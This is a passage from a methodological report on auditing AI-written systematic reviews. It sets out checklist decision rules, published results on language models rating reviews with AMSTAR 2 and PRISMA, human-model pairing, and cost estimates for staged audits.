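| A decision rule | 1, 2*, 3, 4*, 8, 12, 13*, 15* | 1.1, 1.5, 2.1, 2.4, 3.2, 4.1, 4.2, 4.6, A, C |
| Expertise in methods or the subject | 9*, 11*, 14 | 1.2 to 1.4, 2.3, 3.3, 3.4, 4.3 to 4.5, B |

For the first group, a non-expert looks for a statement and copies it out. For example, they can check whether the hepatitis review lists its excluded studies with reasons. With an AI-produced synthesis, the rater also has to compare that list with the system's log, which takes patience but doesn't require expertise.

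For the second group, someone has to decide in advance what counts as "yes". The rules can be short:

- Item 3 (choice of study designs): answer "yes" only if the authors give a reason. "We included only randomised trials" is not a reason.
- Item 8 (description of studies): list the details that matter for the topic, such as dose and length of follow-up, and answer "yes" only if the review gives all of them for every study.
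- Question C (statistical significance): list the outcomes in the protocol and mark which ones the abstract mentions. Answer "no" if the abstract mentions only the significant ones.

A rater could use the last rule to catch a report that promotes one lucky result out of ten. The rater needs a protocol, or at least a list of planned outcomes, but no knowledge of hepatitis.

Expertise is hardest to replace for the third group of items. A non-expert can see that a hepatitis review has a table of bias judgements, but not whether the team judged the trials correctly or overlooked an important flaw (item 9). They may also accept a meta-analysis that adds up patients from all the trials as if they came from a single trial, because the arithmetic is correct (item 11). If a synthesis explains its two null trials by saying that earlier treatment had failed in those patients, a non-expert can see that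 it offers a reason, but it takes a specialist to know whether that reason plausibly accounts for a weaker effect (item 14).

Lunny and colleagues sorted the items for a different purpose, by whether they concern reporting, relevance, bias or the quality of the work. They placed only AMSTAR 2 items 9, 11 and 14 under "quality of conduct", and these are the same three that need an expert here. This doesn't validate the division, but it suggests that non-experts will struggle most when judging how well a team did something rather than whether it did it.

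Non-experts can still prepare these items. For item 9, they can record which assessment tool the team used, whether it covers every included trial and whether a person approved the answers. The expert can then go straight to the judgements.

On AMSTAR 2, a non-expert can sometimes determine the overall rating alone. Two critical flaws are enough for a rating of critically low, and five of the seven critical items are in the first two groups. A synthesis with no protocol and no list of excluded studies is therefore rated critically low, whatever an expert thinks of its statistics. A moderate or high rating requires someone qualified to approve item 9, and item 11 too if there is a meta-analysis, so experts are most useful for the few syntheses that pass everything else.

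### A decision rule for the search

Item 4, on the search, is a good choice for a model rule because it is critical and raters often disagree about it. The rule below keeps AMSTAR 2's requirements and fills in what the tool leaves open. It also requires a search log for AI-produced syntheses.

Before rating begins, a librarian or subject expert lists the databases that count as relevant to the topic and decides whether grey literature matters. For the hepatitis question, the list might contain PubMed, Embase and Cochrane's register of trials. Raters can reuse the list for every synthesis on that topic. The rater then follows these steps and copies the supporting passage at each one.

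1. Count the databases that the synthesis names and that appear on the list. PubMed and MEDLINE count as one, because most of PubMed's records come from MEDLINE. If there are fewer than two, answer "no" and stop.
2. Look for the search terms in the text, the supplements and the logs. If there are none, answer "no" and stop.
3. If an AI system did the searching, look for a log with the date of each search and the number of records that each database returned. If the log is missing or does not cover at least two of the listed databases, answer "no" and stop.
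4. Look for limits on language, date or type of publication. If there is a limit and the authors give no reason for it, answer "no" and stop. A reason must concern the review question, so "we could only read English" does not count.
5. Check for all of the following: a search of reference lists, a search of trial registers, advice from an expert outside the team, a search date within 24 months of completion and, if the list requires it, a search for grey literature. If all of them are there, answer "yes". Otherwise, answer "partial yes".
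6. If a passage is vague or contradicts another one, write down both possible answers and refer the case to the expert.

The invented deep research report from the earlier example mentions PubMed and "other sources", so it fails at step 1. The careful human hepatitis team gets a "partial yes" because, under step 5, a rater cannot count a team member as the expert.

Some of these choices are debatable. In *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis recommend a comprehensive search without restrictions, so a stricter auditor could answer "no" at step 4 whatever the reason for a restriction. Another auditor might think step 5 puts too much weight on outside advice. Either version can work if all raters use the same one.

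A non-expert can't use the rule to judge whether the search terms were good. A search for "triple therapy" could miss trials that name only the third drug, such as telaprevir, and still get a "yes". A non-expert is more likely to discover the problem by measuring relative recall.

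## Using a language model to fill in the checklist

Non-expert raters spend much of their time finding passages, copying them out and applying written rules to them. A language model can do this too, so an auditor might let one fill in the checklist and have a person check its answers. Whether this is safe depends on how often the model is wrong and whether the person notices the errors.

### How the procedure works

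The auditor gives the model the review, its supplements, the checklist and any decision rules. For each item, the model returns an answer, a quotation from the review and a reason. A person then looks up the quotation and accepts or overrules the answer. The table gives an example using an invented hepatitis review.

| Item | Model's answer | Quotation | Model's reason | Person's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
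| 5. Duplicate selection | Yes | "Two authors independently screened all records" | Two people selected the studies | Accept |
| 7. Excluded studies | Yes | "We excluded 41 articles after full-text review" | The authors report their exclusions | Change to "no", because a total is not a list |
| 13. Bias in the interpretation | Yes | "Dropout was high in some trials" | The authors discuss bias | Change to "no", because the decision rule requires the direction of the bias |

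Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues used a similar format in *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*. They prompted the models for one to three quotations per item, then the reasoning, then the rating. The quotations were nearly always genuine, with a median similarity to the source text of 99%. But the models supplied only about 0.6 quotations per item on the original AMSTAR, and some models occasionally quoted the instructions instead of the review. An auditor should therefore reject any "yes" without a quotation from the review.

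The model needs the wording of the checklist items. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (Kataoka, So and colleagues, 2025) found that ten models averaged 45% accuracy when given only the review, and about 79% when also given the PRISMA checklist. The checklist's file format made no noticeable difference.

### How often models agree with people

Forero, Abreu and colleagues (2025) report the least favourable results in *Automated analyses of risk of bias and critical appraisal of systematic reviews*. They compared ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen with human experts on 20 reviews. Gemini did best, but its accuracy was only 70% on AMSTAR 2 and 58% on ROBIS. Some of the chatbots were too lenient.

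A larger test, reported in *Assessing the methodologic quality of systematic reviews using generative large language models* (Yao, Ergun and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. The team built a tool on GPT-4 and applied it to 114 urology reviews that pairs of people had already rated. With only the 16 AMSTAR 2 items as instructions, the tool agreed with the human answers 75% of the time and gave 89% of the reviews the correct overall rating. The team then gave it step-by-step instructions for the critical items, similar to those on the human raters' form. Agreement on these items rose from 77% to about 93%, and the share of reviews given the correct overall rating rose to 93%.

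Zhou and Hu (2025), in *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, report "high" consistency between people, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 on 91 papers, but only 28 of the assessments used AMSTAR 2. They measured consistency by entropy, which for three raters is 0 if all agree on an item, 0.92 if one differs and 1.58 if all three differ. The average for AMSTAR 2 was 0.70, so the raters disagreed on somewhere between 44% and 76% of the answers. The prompt may partly explain the disagreement, because it did not offer "partial yes" as an answer. Agreement was lowest on item 4, the search, where human raters can choose "partial yes".

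### Why accuracy needs a base rate

An accuracy of 89% has to be compared with the base rate, the share of reviews in the most common category. Of the 200 reviews that Lunny and colleagues studied, 62.5% were critically low on AMSTAR 2, so a program that always answered "critically low" would be right 62.5% of the time.

Yao and colleagues do not state the base rate in their sample, but their item results put limits on it. According to the human raters, 102 of the 114 reviews failed item 7, on excluded studies, and 87 failed item 13, on bias in the interpretation. At least 75 reviews (102 + 87 − 114), or 66%, must have failed both and so been critically low. At the other end, the paper puts 2.3% of reviews in the high category and 3.5% in the moderate one, which leaves at most 94% for critically low. (The paper also gives these groups as six and nine reviews, which would be 13% of 114 and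 would lower the limit to 87%.)

A program that ignored the reviews and always answered "critically low" would therefore have been right somewhere between 66% and 94% of the time. The tool's 89% is much better than that if the true figure is near 66%, but worse if it is near 94%.

The tool could get so many overall ratings right because most of its mistakes didn't change them. At 77% accuracy on each critical item, it would get all seven right for only 16% of reviews (0.77⁷) if its errors were independent. But a review with four critical flaws gets the same overall rating even if the tool overlooks two of them.

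The same comparison is possible for each critical item. The second column shows how often someone would be right by always giving the more common answer.

| Critical item | Always giving the more common answer | GPT-4 with the items only | GPT-4 with stepwise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Protocol | 61% | 60% | 92% |
| 4. Search | 93% | 92% | 93% |
| 7. Excluded studies | 89% | 90% | 93% |
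| 9. Risk of bias | 73% | 73% | 89% |
| 11. Meta-analysis methods | 51% | 62% | 95% |
| 13. Bias in the interpretation | 76% | 89% | 92% |
| 15. Publication bias | 65% | 62% | 96% |

The tool clearly beat the constant answer on only two of the seven items without stepwise instructions, and on five with them. The remaining two were the search and the list of excluded studies, the items that matter most for completeness. Yao and colleagues explain that the tool had trouble finding information in supplements, where the list of excluded studies usually appears.

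These figures are only a rough guide, because some of them can't be right. For item 2, the paper reports that the tool with basic instructions was correct for 98% of the reviews that met the item and 76% of those that did not, but that overall agreement was 60%. Overall agreement should fall between 76% and 98%.

An auditor choosing a model should check how many good reviews it rated as good. A model that rated every good review critically low could still have high overall accuracy, but it would be useless for finding trustworthy syntheses.

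### Passing too much and flagging too much

A model can pass an item that the review doesn't meet, or flag a problem that isn't there. Kataoka and colleagues found that models differ in how often they make each mistake. When they had Qwen3-Max apply PRISMA to 120 rehabilitation reviews, it recognised 95.1% of the items that the reviews reported (its sensitivity) but only 49.3% of the gaps (its specificity).

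GPT-5 had the opposite tendency on a smaller set of ten emergency medicine reviews, with a sensitivity of 77.2% and a specificity of 85.7%. The table applies both sets of figures to 100 PRISMA items, of which 63 are reported and 37 are missing, about the same split as in the rehabilitation reviews.

| | Qwen3-Max | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported items that the model passes | 60 | 49 |
| Reported items that it wrongly flags | 3 | 14 |
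| Missing items that it flags | 18 | 32 |
| Missing items that it wrongly passes | 19 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 80% |

Always answering "reported" would score 63%. The two models are almost equally accurate, but checking their answers involves different work. About a quarter of Qwen3-Max's passes are wrong (19 of 79), so someone who checks only the flagged items will miss most of its errors. About a tenth of GPT-5's passes are wrong (5 of 54), but so are almost a third of its flags (14 of 46).

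Kataoka and colleagues suggest that models with high sensitivity may be better for a first screening. The reverse is true for an auditor looking for gaps, because false alarms take some time to check, but nobody will look again at a gap the model has passed.

Qwen3-Max's errors were concentrated in particular items. Human raters found 15 reviews that did not adequately report how the team selected studies, and the model passed 14 of them. It also passed 27 of the 28 reviews that did not adequately report how the team assessed risk of bias. On 14 items, it missed every gap. A person should answer such items without the model's help. An auditor can identify them by testing the model on a few reviews that people have already rated.

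### Repeating the same question

As with screening, repeated runs show whether a model's answers are stable, but not whether they are right. In the study by Woelfle and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer on 87% of AMSTAR items when run twice, but only 53% of its answers matched the human ones. In the test by Yao and colleagues, all three runs agreed on 85% of answers overall, but on only 45% for item 12, which concerns how biased studies affect the pooled result.

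The most consistent tool was also one of the most accurate. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment of the methodological quality*, Germini, Arienti and Schünemann (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 by training it further on 300 reviews that people had rated. They used ReMarQ, a checklist of 27 yes-or-no questions about reported methods. On 100 other reviews, the model was 96.5% accurate, with a kappa of 0.90. When they ran it 60 times on the same reviews, its answers to 18 of the 27 questions never changed, and only 11% of the reviews had any inconsistent answers.

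GPT-3.5 was the weakest of the five models that Woelfle and colleagues tried on AMSTAR, so clear questions and good examples may matter more than using the newest model. But AMSTAR 2 has harder questions than ReMarQ, and few auditors have 300 rated reviews to train a model on.

### Sending the doubtful items to a person

Woelfle and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace part of the second rater's work. They used 112 reviews on pediatric surgery that two surgeons had rated with the original AMSTAR for an earlier study. Each surgeon's answers matched their final consensus 89% of the time. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, matched the consensus 74% of the time.

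To limit human review to the harder items, the researchers first tried combining nine runs of five models. They kept an answer only if enough runs agreed and sent the remaining items to a person.

| Runs that had to agree | Items sent to a person | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 6% | 74% |
| 7 of 9 | 47% | 81% |
| 9 of 9 | 84% | 89% |

The models matched a single surgeon's accuracy only when a person had to answer 84% of the items, which saves very little work.

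Pairing one surgeon with one model worked better. The first surgeon and Claude 3 Opus gave the same answer on 837 of 1,199 items, and 95% of these answers matched the consensus. The other 362 items (30%) would go to the second surgeon. If the two surgeons settled all of them as they had originally, 97% of the final answers would match the consensus, compared with 89% for one surgeon alone.

The model was right on 90 of the 362 disputed items, so it would have flagged at least 90 of the surgeon's mistakes. It would have missed another 39 because it gave the same wrong answer. Although the model was a worse rater than the surgeon, it would have caught about 70% of the surgeon's errors.

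The real benefit is probably smaller, because the surgeon's answers helped form the consensus, which inflates agreement with it. Woelfle and colleagues also point out that the second rater may have to read most of the review anyway to answer the disputed items.

### When disagreement points to a badly worded item

If a model and a person keep disagreeing on the same item, the item itself may be at fault. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) used such disagreements to rewrite a checklist. It has 21 yes-or-no items about studies that group people by how they change over time, such as how quickly they recover from trauma. The checklist is for primary studies, but it shares some of AMSTAR 2's problems.

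One item asked whether the authors had reported the size of each group "for all models tested", meaning all the statistical models they had tried. The five language models often found the group sizes for one statistical model and answered "yes", while the human raters answered "no" because the sizes for the other models were missing. The researchers split the item into two questions, one about the final model and one about all the models tested. They also replaced vague terms elsewhere with concrete examples and dropped four items.

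On the 38 trauma studies used to find the problems, kappa between each language model and the human raters rose from 0.31–0.52 to 0.42–0.73 with the revised checklist. Part of this gain must come from dropping difficult items rather than improving them. The researchers also converted the old human answers to fit the new items instead of rating the studies again. On two new topics, kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.72, so the revised checklist works about as well elsewhere, but the researchers did not run the old version on those topics for comparison.

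Item 13 of AMSTAR 2 has a similar weakness, since a review may discuss bias for one outcome and ignore it for another. An auditor could split it into two questions:

- Do the authors discuss how bias may have affected the main outcome?
- Do they do so for every outcome mentioned in the conclusions?

The decision rule would then specify which of these a review has to meet for a "yes". To find other items that need such a rule, an auditor can run a model on about ten syntheses that people have already rated and read the cases where the model's ratings differ from theirs. Sometimes the model will be wrong, but if two people also read the item differently after seeing the model's reason, the rule needs rewriting before the audit starts.

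### The models tested so far

Newer models have superseded every model in these studies. Woelfle and colleagues used models from 2023 and early 2024, and the tool built by Yao and colleagues ran on GPT-4. The most recent models in the PRISMA test were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025. They scored 80% and 81% on ten reviews, while the older GPT-4o scored 69%.

No published study appears to have tested a model released in 2026 on AMSTAR 2 or ROBIS. Research in this area takes a long time to appear. Lai, Lin and Liu ran a test on randomised trials between December 2024 and February 2025 and published it in September 2026 as *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*. *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study*, by Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues, compares GPT-5 Pro with experts on each major step of producing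 a review, rather than on rating one.

Current models probably do better than these figures, particularly at finding passages in long documents. An auditor can check this by testing a model on reviews with known ratings. But even a perfect rater would not match the human answers every time, because people make mistakes. In the surgery reviews, each surgeon differed from the consensus on about one item in nine.

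### Accepting a fluent answer without checking it

A model's answer comes with a quotation and a plausible reason, so a tired rater may accept it without opening the review. If the surgeon in Woelfle and colleagues' study had accepted every answer from Claude 3 Opus, accuracy would have fallen from 89% to 74%. The good results from pairing a surgeon with a model depend on the surgeon having rated the reviews without seeing the model's answers. They don't show how well the usual procedure works, in which the person sees the model's answer first.

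For *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* (2026), Lloyd, Del Sol Calderon and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate 220 meta-analyses with AMSTAR 2. Two people checked a random sample of 25 and judged 371 of 384 answers (96.6%) correct. The team had supplied the supplements and protocols and refined the prompt several times, which may have helped. But 96.6% is higher than the agreement trained people usually reach when they work separately, and the paper doesn't say whether the checkers wrote down their own answers before seeing the model's.

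Claude Sonnet 4 failed 209 of the 220 meta-analyses on item 13, which covers whether a review accounts for risk of bias when interpreting its results. Only 137 had more than one critical flaw, so item 13 was the only critical flaw in at least 72 of the remaining 83. If the model was too strict on this item and the checkers accepted its judgments, at least 72 ratings of "low" should have been moderate or high.

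None of these studies measured how often raters accept a wrong answer because it sounds convincing. An auditor can still take some precautions:

- The rater answers the critical items before seeing the model's answers. This comes closest to the pairing that Woelfle and colleagues tested, but it saves less work.
- Software checks that each quotation appears in the review. This catches invented quotations, but not a genuine one that fails to answer the question, such as "We excluded 41 articles" for item 7.
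- The auditor secretly changes some of the model's answers and counts how many of the changes the rater catches. If the rater catches six out of ten, a good share of the model's real errors are probably getting through too. The auditor then restores the original answers. None of the studies tried this.

### When the author and the rater share blind spots

A further problem arises if the same model, or a similar one, both writes and rates a synthesis. Suppose a model writes the hepatitis synthesis and fails to detect that leaving out patients who quit treatment makes triple therapy look better. If the same model then rates the synthesis on item 9, it will probably miss the flaw again, for the same reason that a second screening run tends to miss the same studies as the first.

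Using several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because models can share the same errors. Given how accurate each model was in Woelfle and colleagues' study, independent errors on yes-or-no questions would have made fewer than 1% of the nine runs' unanimous answers wrong. Instead, 11% of the unanimous AMSTAR answers and about 12% of the unanimous PRISMA answers were wrong. The models came from three companies, so choosing a rater from a different company doesn't remove the problem. The five models that van der Kuil and colleagues tested came from four companies, and they also shared an error. They often accepted partial reporting as complete.

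None of these studies set out to test models on syntheses written by AI, so it is unclear whether a model is more lenient towards its own writing. Until someone measures this, the auditor should do the rating with a model from a different company than the one whose model wrote the synthesis, and have a person answer the critical items independently. The surgeon and Claude 3 Opus made fairly different mistakes, which is some evidence that a person adds more than another model would.

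A person should also choose the known studies used to measure relative recall. If the model that wrote the synthesis makes this list, it may omit the same two null trials from both the list and the synthesis, and the synthesis will appear complete.

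## Time, cost and the design of an affordable audit

Even with a language model's help, a person has to read each synthesis and answer the most important items, so the cost of an audit depends mainly on how long this takes. Average times for one rating range from 11 to 51 minutes for AMSTAR 2 and from 14 to 64 minutes for ROBIS.

### How long a rating takes

The table shows the published times, including Pieper and colleagues' final means for all 30 reviews, as cited by Perry and colleagues. After 12 reviews, Pieper and colleagues had reported means of 19 minutes for AMSTAR 2 and 17 for ROBIS.

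| Study | AMSTAR 2 (minutes) | ROBIS (minutes) | What the times leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shea and colleagues | 15 to 32 (range) | Not tested | Reading the review and reaching agreement |
| Pieper and colleagues | 18 (mean) | 16 (mean) | Reaching agreement |
| Gates and colleagues | 19.7 (median) | 28.7 (median) | Reaching agreement, which took another 4.6 minutes for AMSTAR 2 and 10.9 for ROBIS |
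| Perry and colleagues | 11.1 to 18.7 (means of three raters) | 14.1 to 43.3 (means of three raters) | Reaching agreement |
| The volunteers who rated 200 reviews | 51 (median) | 64 (median) | Reading the review and reaching agreement |

It is unclear whether the times in the three middle rows include reading the review. The paper on the 200 reviews says in its introduction that published times exclude reading, but says in its discussion that these three include it. Eleven minutes is very little time to read a review and answer 16 questions about it, so at least some of the figures probably exclude reading.

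Much of the spread in times comes from how much the raters wrote down. The third rater in the study by Perry and colleagues was the fastest of the three on AMSTAR 2 (11 minutes) and by far the slowest on ROBIS (43 minutes). This rater copied the evidence from each review into the ROBIS form, as the guide recommends, while the other two made only brief notes. Inexperience can't explain the slower time, because the rater had helped to develop ROBIS. The volunteers who took longest also had to support each answer with a quotation and a reason. An auditor should plan for these longer times, because nobody can check a rating quickly without the quotations.

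The order of the tools also affects how long they take. AMSTAR 2 took the volunteers a median of 51 minutes when they used it first, but 15 when they used it after ROBIS. The median for ROBIS fell only from 64 minutes to 53 when it came second. Going by these medians, completing both would take about 79 minutes starting with ROBIS and 104 starting with AMSTAR 2. Pieper and colleagues always used AMSTAR 2 first, which probably made ROBIS look quicker than it is.

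Raters get faster with practice. The volunteers' times levelled off after about five ratings with AMSTAR 2 and 12 with ROBIS. These numbers are rough, because only 14 of the 27 volunteers reported their times, for 61 reviews, and one person supplied 22 of those. The times also don't measure accuracy, so a rater who has stopped getting faster may still be making mistakes.

### What a full audit costs

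A full audit here means that two people rate a synthesis independently with AMSTAR 2 and then agree on their answers. The estimate below assumes that each person spends:

- 51 minutes on the rating, the volunteers' median
- 30 minutes on reading the synthesis, which is a guess
- 10 minutes on reaching agreement, about twice the median that Gates and colleagues found

The total is 2 × (51 + 30 + 10) = 182 minutes, or about three hours. For 1,000 syntheses it is about 3,030 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

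The price also depends on who does the work. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five people online, all with graduate degrees, to judge AI-written research reports, and paid them an average of $31 an hour. At that rate a full audit costs $94. Specialists cost more. Most of the paid lawyers who evaluated legal work for *JudgmentBench* (2026) earned $100 to $150 an hour, and at $125 an hour the same audit would cost $379.

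| Assumptions | Minutes for both raters | Cost at $31 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 182 | $94 |
| Ratings and agreement as fast as in the study by Gates and colleagues | 109 | $56 |
| ROBIS instead of AMSTAR 2 | 208 | $107 |
| An hour of reading each | 242 | $125 |

These figures exclude the search for missing studies, requests for logs, expert advice and training. Five practice ratings with AMSTAR 2, at 81 minutes each including reading, take almost seven hours. That is little time for a rater who goes on to assess 200 syntheses, but someone with a single synthesis to check would spend far longer learning the tool than using it.

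### What evaluators of AI work pay now

One way to judge whether $94 is realistic is to compare it with what people already spend on evaluating long documents written by AI.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional work in 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation ranked pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Grading a task for the first time took an expert 109 minutes on average. The researchers value that time at $86, based on median wages, but say that people this experienced probably cost more.

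*ReportLogic* (2026), a test of the reasoning in research reports, paid annotators about $28 for each pair of reports they compared. Hwang and colleagues' experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, which works out at about $25.

| Task | Cost of people's time |
|---|---|
| Ranking three research reports (Hwang and colleagues) | About $25 |
| Comparing two research reports (*ReportLogic*) | About $28 |
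| Grading a professional task for the first time (Patwardhan and colleagues) | $86 |
| Full AMSTAR 2 audit by two people | $94 |

A full audit therefore costs three to four times as much as the cheaper comparisons, but only slightly more than one expert's first look at a GDPval task. OpenAI paid for many of these. Its main results include 1,980 comparisons for each model (220 tasks, three attempts at each and three graders for each attempt). At an hour each, these comparisons take about 2,000 hours per model, two-thirds of the time needed to fully audit 1,000 syntheses. The total is lower if graders ranked several models' work at once.

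Large companies will therefore pay for this much human judgement when they want to compare models, but a hospital or a charity may not pay as much to check one document. Hwang and colleagues also found that overall preferences are best for ranking systems, while judging a particular quality of a report requires separate questions about that quality, so a cheap ranking can't replace an audit.

Most other evaluations rely on models and use people only to check them. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research tools, a model made 2,304 evaluations of reports at about 27 cents each. People labelled only 12 reports, with two independent labels on each of 3,695 points and a third person to settle disagreements. This makes sense for a benchmark, where random errors partly cancel out in the average, but a client with one synthesis doesn't get that benefit.

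The price that a client should accept also depends on the alternative. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than a human expert. Once they added the time to review the work and redo whatever was not good enough, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as having the expert do everything. Their cost formula implies that using AI saves money only if

M + R < w × H

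where M is the cost of the AI's work, R is the cost of reviewing it, H is the cost of doing the work by hand and w is the share of the AI's work that is good enough to use. For a systematic review, M might be $30, the upper end of the projected model fees for a small review by meta-pipe. The most efficient human workflow on record takes 61 hours, which makes H about $1,890 at $31 an hour. With a $94 audit, w must exceed 124 / 1,890, or about 7%.

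That threshold is low, but a client who insists on a high or moderate AMSTAR 2 rating may not reach it, because most AI-produced syntheses will be rated critically low. The formula also leaves out the harm done by a bad synthesis that passes the audit. In medicine, that harm could far exceed the cost of the review.

### Extra raters or one expert

An auditor can improve on a single rater by adding more people or by hiring someone better qualified. If each of three raters is right with probability *p* on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

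p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For raters who are right 75% of the time, this is 0.42 + 0.42, or 84%. With five such raters it is 90%.

Raters' errors are rarely independent, however. Suppose a badly worded item causes every rater to err in the same 15% of cases. If each rater is right 75% of the time overall, each must be right in 88% of the remaining cases. Adding raters can correct errors in those remaining cases, but not in the 15% where every rater is wrong.

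| Number of raters | Majority is right if errors are independent | Majority is right if all raters share a misreading in 15% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 90% | 84% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | 85% |

Majority voting reduces accuracy on questions that most raters get wrong. If each of three independent raters has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 35% of the time. This could happen with AMSTAR 2 item 11, because a faulty meta-analysis can look sensible to people without statistical training.

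An expert at $125 an hour costs about as much as four non-experts at $31 an hour each. Extra non-experts make sense for items where the usual mistake is to overlook a passage, such as the list of excluded studies. For items 9, 11 and 14, which need expertise in methods or the subject, the money is better spent on an expert.

Experts make mistakes too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports about their own fields. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four-fifths of the test claims contained planted errors, so rejecting every one would have scored about 80%.

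The specialists did much better when they had an argument to assess. In later rounds, AI agents challenged the answers with evidence, and the specialists decided whether to accept each challenge. After four rounds, their accuracy had risen to 90.9%. Some of the gain may come from seeing the same claims more than once. The task was harder than most checklist items, since verifying one claim can take hours of searching the literature. Still, the result suggests that an auditor should send an expert a specific dispute with the relevant passages instead of a blank checklist.

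A second expert won't always agree with the first. In GDPval, human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the experts in Hwang and colleagues' study agreed 55% of the time.

### A four-stage audit

An audit can cost less if non-experts and a model do most of the work and an expert handles only the difficult cases. The design below is for auditing 1,000 syntheses by the same AI system. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and several of the numbers are assumptions.

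Stage 1 is a screen on the seven critical AMSTAR 2 items (2, 4, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15). One trained non-expert reads the synthesis and answers each item by written decision rules, with a quotation for each answer. The answers to item 9 and, if there is a meta-analysis, item 11 are provisional. The volunteers averaged 3.19 minutes per item, so seven items take about 22 minutes, plus 30 for reading. The 22-minute estimate may be too low, because the study didn't time items separately and the critical ones include some of the hardest. If there is no meta-analysis, only five critical items apply, and they take about 16 minutes.

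To keep the screen simple, the rater can decide only whether each answer is "no", without separating "yes" from "partial yes". *ResearchRubrics* (2025), another test of AI research tools, reports that agreement between people and models was about 20 percentage points higher with two grades than with three. Most of that gain may come from having fewer options, since chance agreement is also higher with two. The two-way choice still saves time, and it fits the convention that only a "no" on a critical item counts as a critical flaw.

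In stage 2, a model makes a first pass, answering all 16 items with quotations. It comes from a different company than the model that wrote the synthesis. Software checks that the quotations are genuine. The rater doesn't see the model's answers until the screen is complete, then rechecks every critical item where the two differ. In the test on surgery reviews, a surgeon and a model disagreed on 30% of the original AMSTAR items. At that rate, the rater would recheck about two critical items, which takes seven minutes.

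Running the model costs very little. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending $130 on 5,586 judgements about research reports, or 2.3 cents each, so AMSTAR 2's 16 items would cost about 37 cents. Long supplements would raise this, but even a tenfold increase would keep the total under $4. Cheaper judging models exist, but they may not provide an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares one such model with several language models, and its subtitle describes that model as "Cheaper, Faster, and Wrong in the Same Places".

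**Stage 3** is a recall check on a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 syntheses. For each one, someone measures relative recall and looks up what the missing studies found, which is estimated to take two hours. The sample has to be random, because an operator who knew which syntheses the auditor would check could prepare those more carefully.

**Stage 4: an expert for flagged items.** The expert reviews syntheses that have at most one critical flaw so far, and those with a dispute that the decision rules can't settle. The first group might deserve a better rating than critically low, so someone qualified has to approve items 9 and 11. The estimate assumes 200 syntheses in total, at an hour each.

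| Stage | Hours of people's time for 1,000 syntheses | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screen | 872 | $27,000 | Methods that the synthesis describes but the system never used, and missing studies |
| 2. Model's first pass | 112 | $3,800 | Errors that the model shares with the rater or with the system that wrote the synthesis |
| 3. Recall check | 200 | $6,200 | Omissions in the other 900 syntheses, and studies that are hard for anyone to find |
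| 4. Expert | 200 | $25,000 | Any problem that nobody flagged |
| Total | 1,384 | $62,000 | |

At $62 per synthesis, the staged audit costs about a third less than the full one and takes less than half the time. It also includes an expert and a search for missing studies, which the full audit doesn't. Its price falls between those of the *ReportLogic* comparisons and the GDPval reviews, so it is realistic by current standards. The main drawback is that most syntheses have only one human reader, and usually only a model answers the nine non-critical items.

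The total cost depends most on how many cases reach the expert. If half the syntheses, rather than a fifth, needed an hour of expert time, the cost would rise by $37,500 to about $99,500, more than that of the full audit. Clear decision rules are therefore worth some effort, because each dispute they settle saves expert time. Longer reading times matter less, since an extra half hour per synthesis would add $15,500.

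A client who only wants to find the few syntheses with good ratings can save money in stage 1 by having the rater first check for a protocol and a list of excluded studies. This takes about six minutes, and the rater stops if both are missing, since the rating is then critically low. If 700 of the 1,000 syntheses lack both, the client saves about 535 hours, or $16,600. But nobody will have read those 700 for slant, and some may have sound conclusions.

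The auditor should also send the expert a few unflagged syntheses. In the surgery test, the model would have missed about 30% of the surgeon's errors, and stage 4 as described would never reveal mistakes that the two share. Checking twenty of these syntheses, chosen at random, would add $2,500 to the cost and give a rough idea of how many problems go undetected.

The recall check has a similar limit. If 20 of the 100 sampled syntheses leave out studies that would change their conclusions, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all 1,000 with this fault is about 13% to 29%. That is precise enough to decide whether to trust the AI system in general, but it doesn't identify the faulty syntheses among the 900 that weren't sampled. If only 20 of the 1,000 have a serious omission, there is a 12% chance that the sample contains none of them.

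### Auditing a single synthesis

Someone with only one synthesis can't sample, so the recall check has to cover that synthesis. All four stages then take about four hours and cost about $218, including an hour of an expert's time but not the rater's training.

It makes sense to move the recall check to the start. If the hepatitis C synthesis missed several known trials that found no benefit, the client learns after two hours, for $62, that the synthesis's conclusion needs to be revised. The remaining stages are worth paying for only if the synthesis found most of the known studies, or if the ones it missed would not change the answer.
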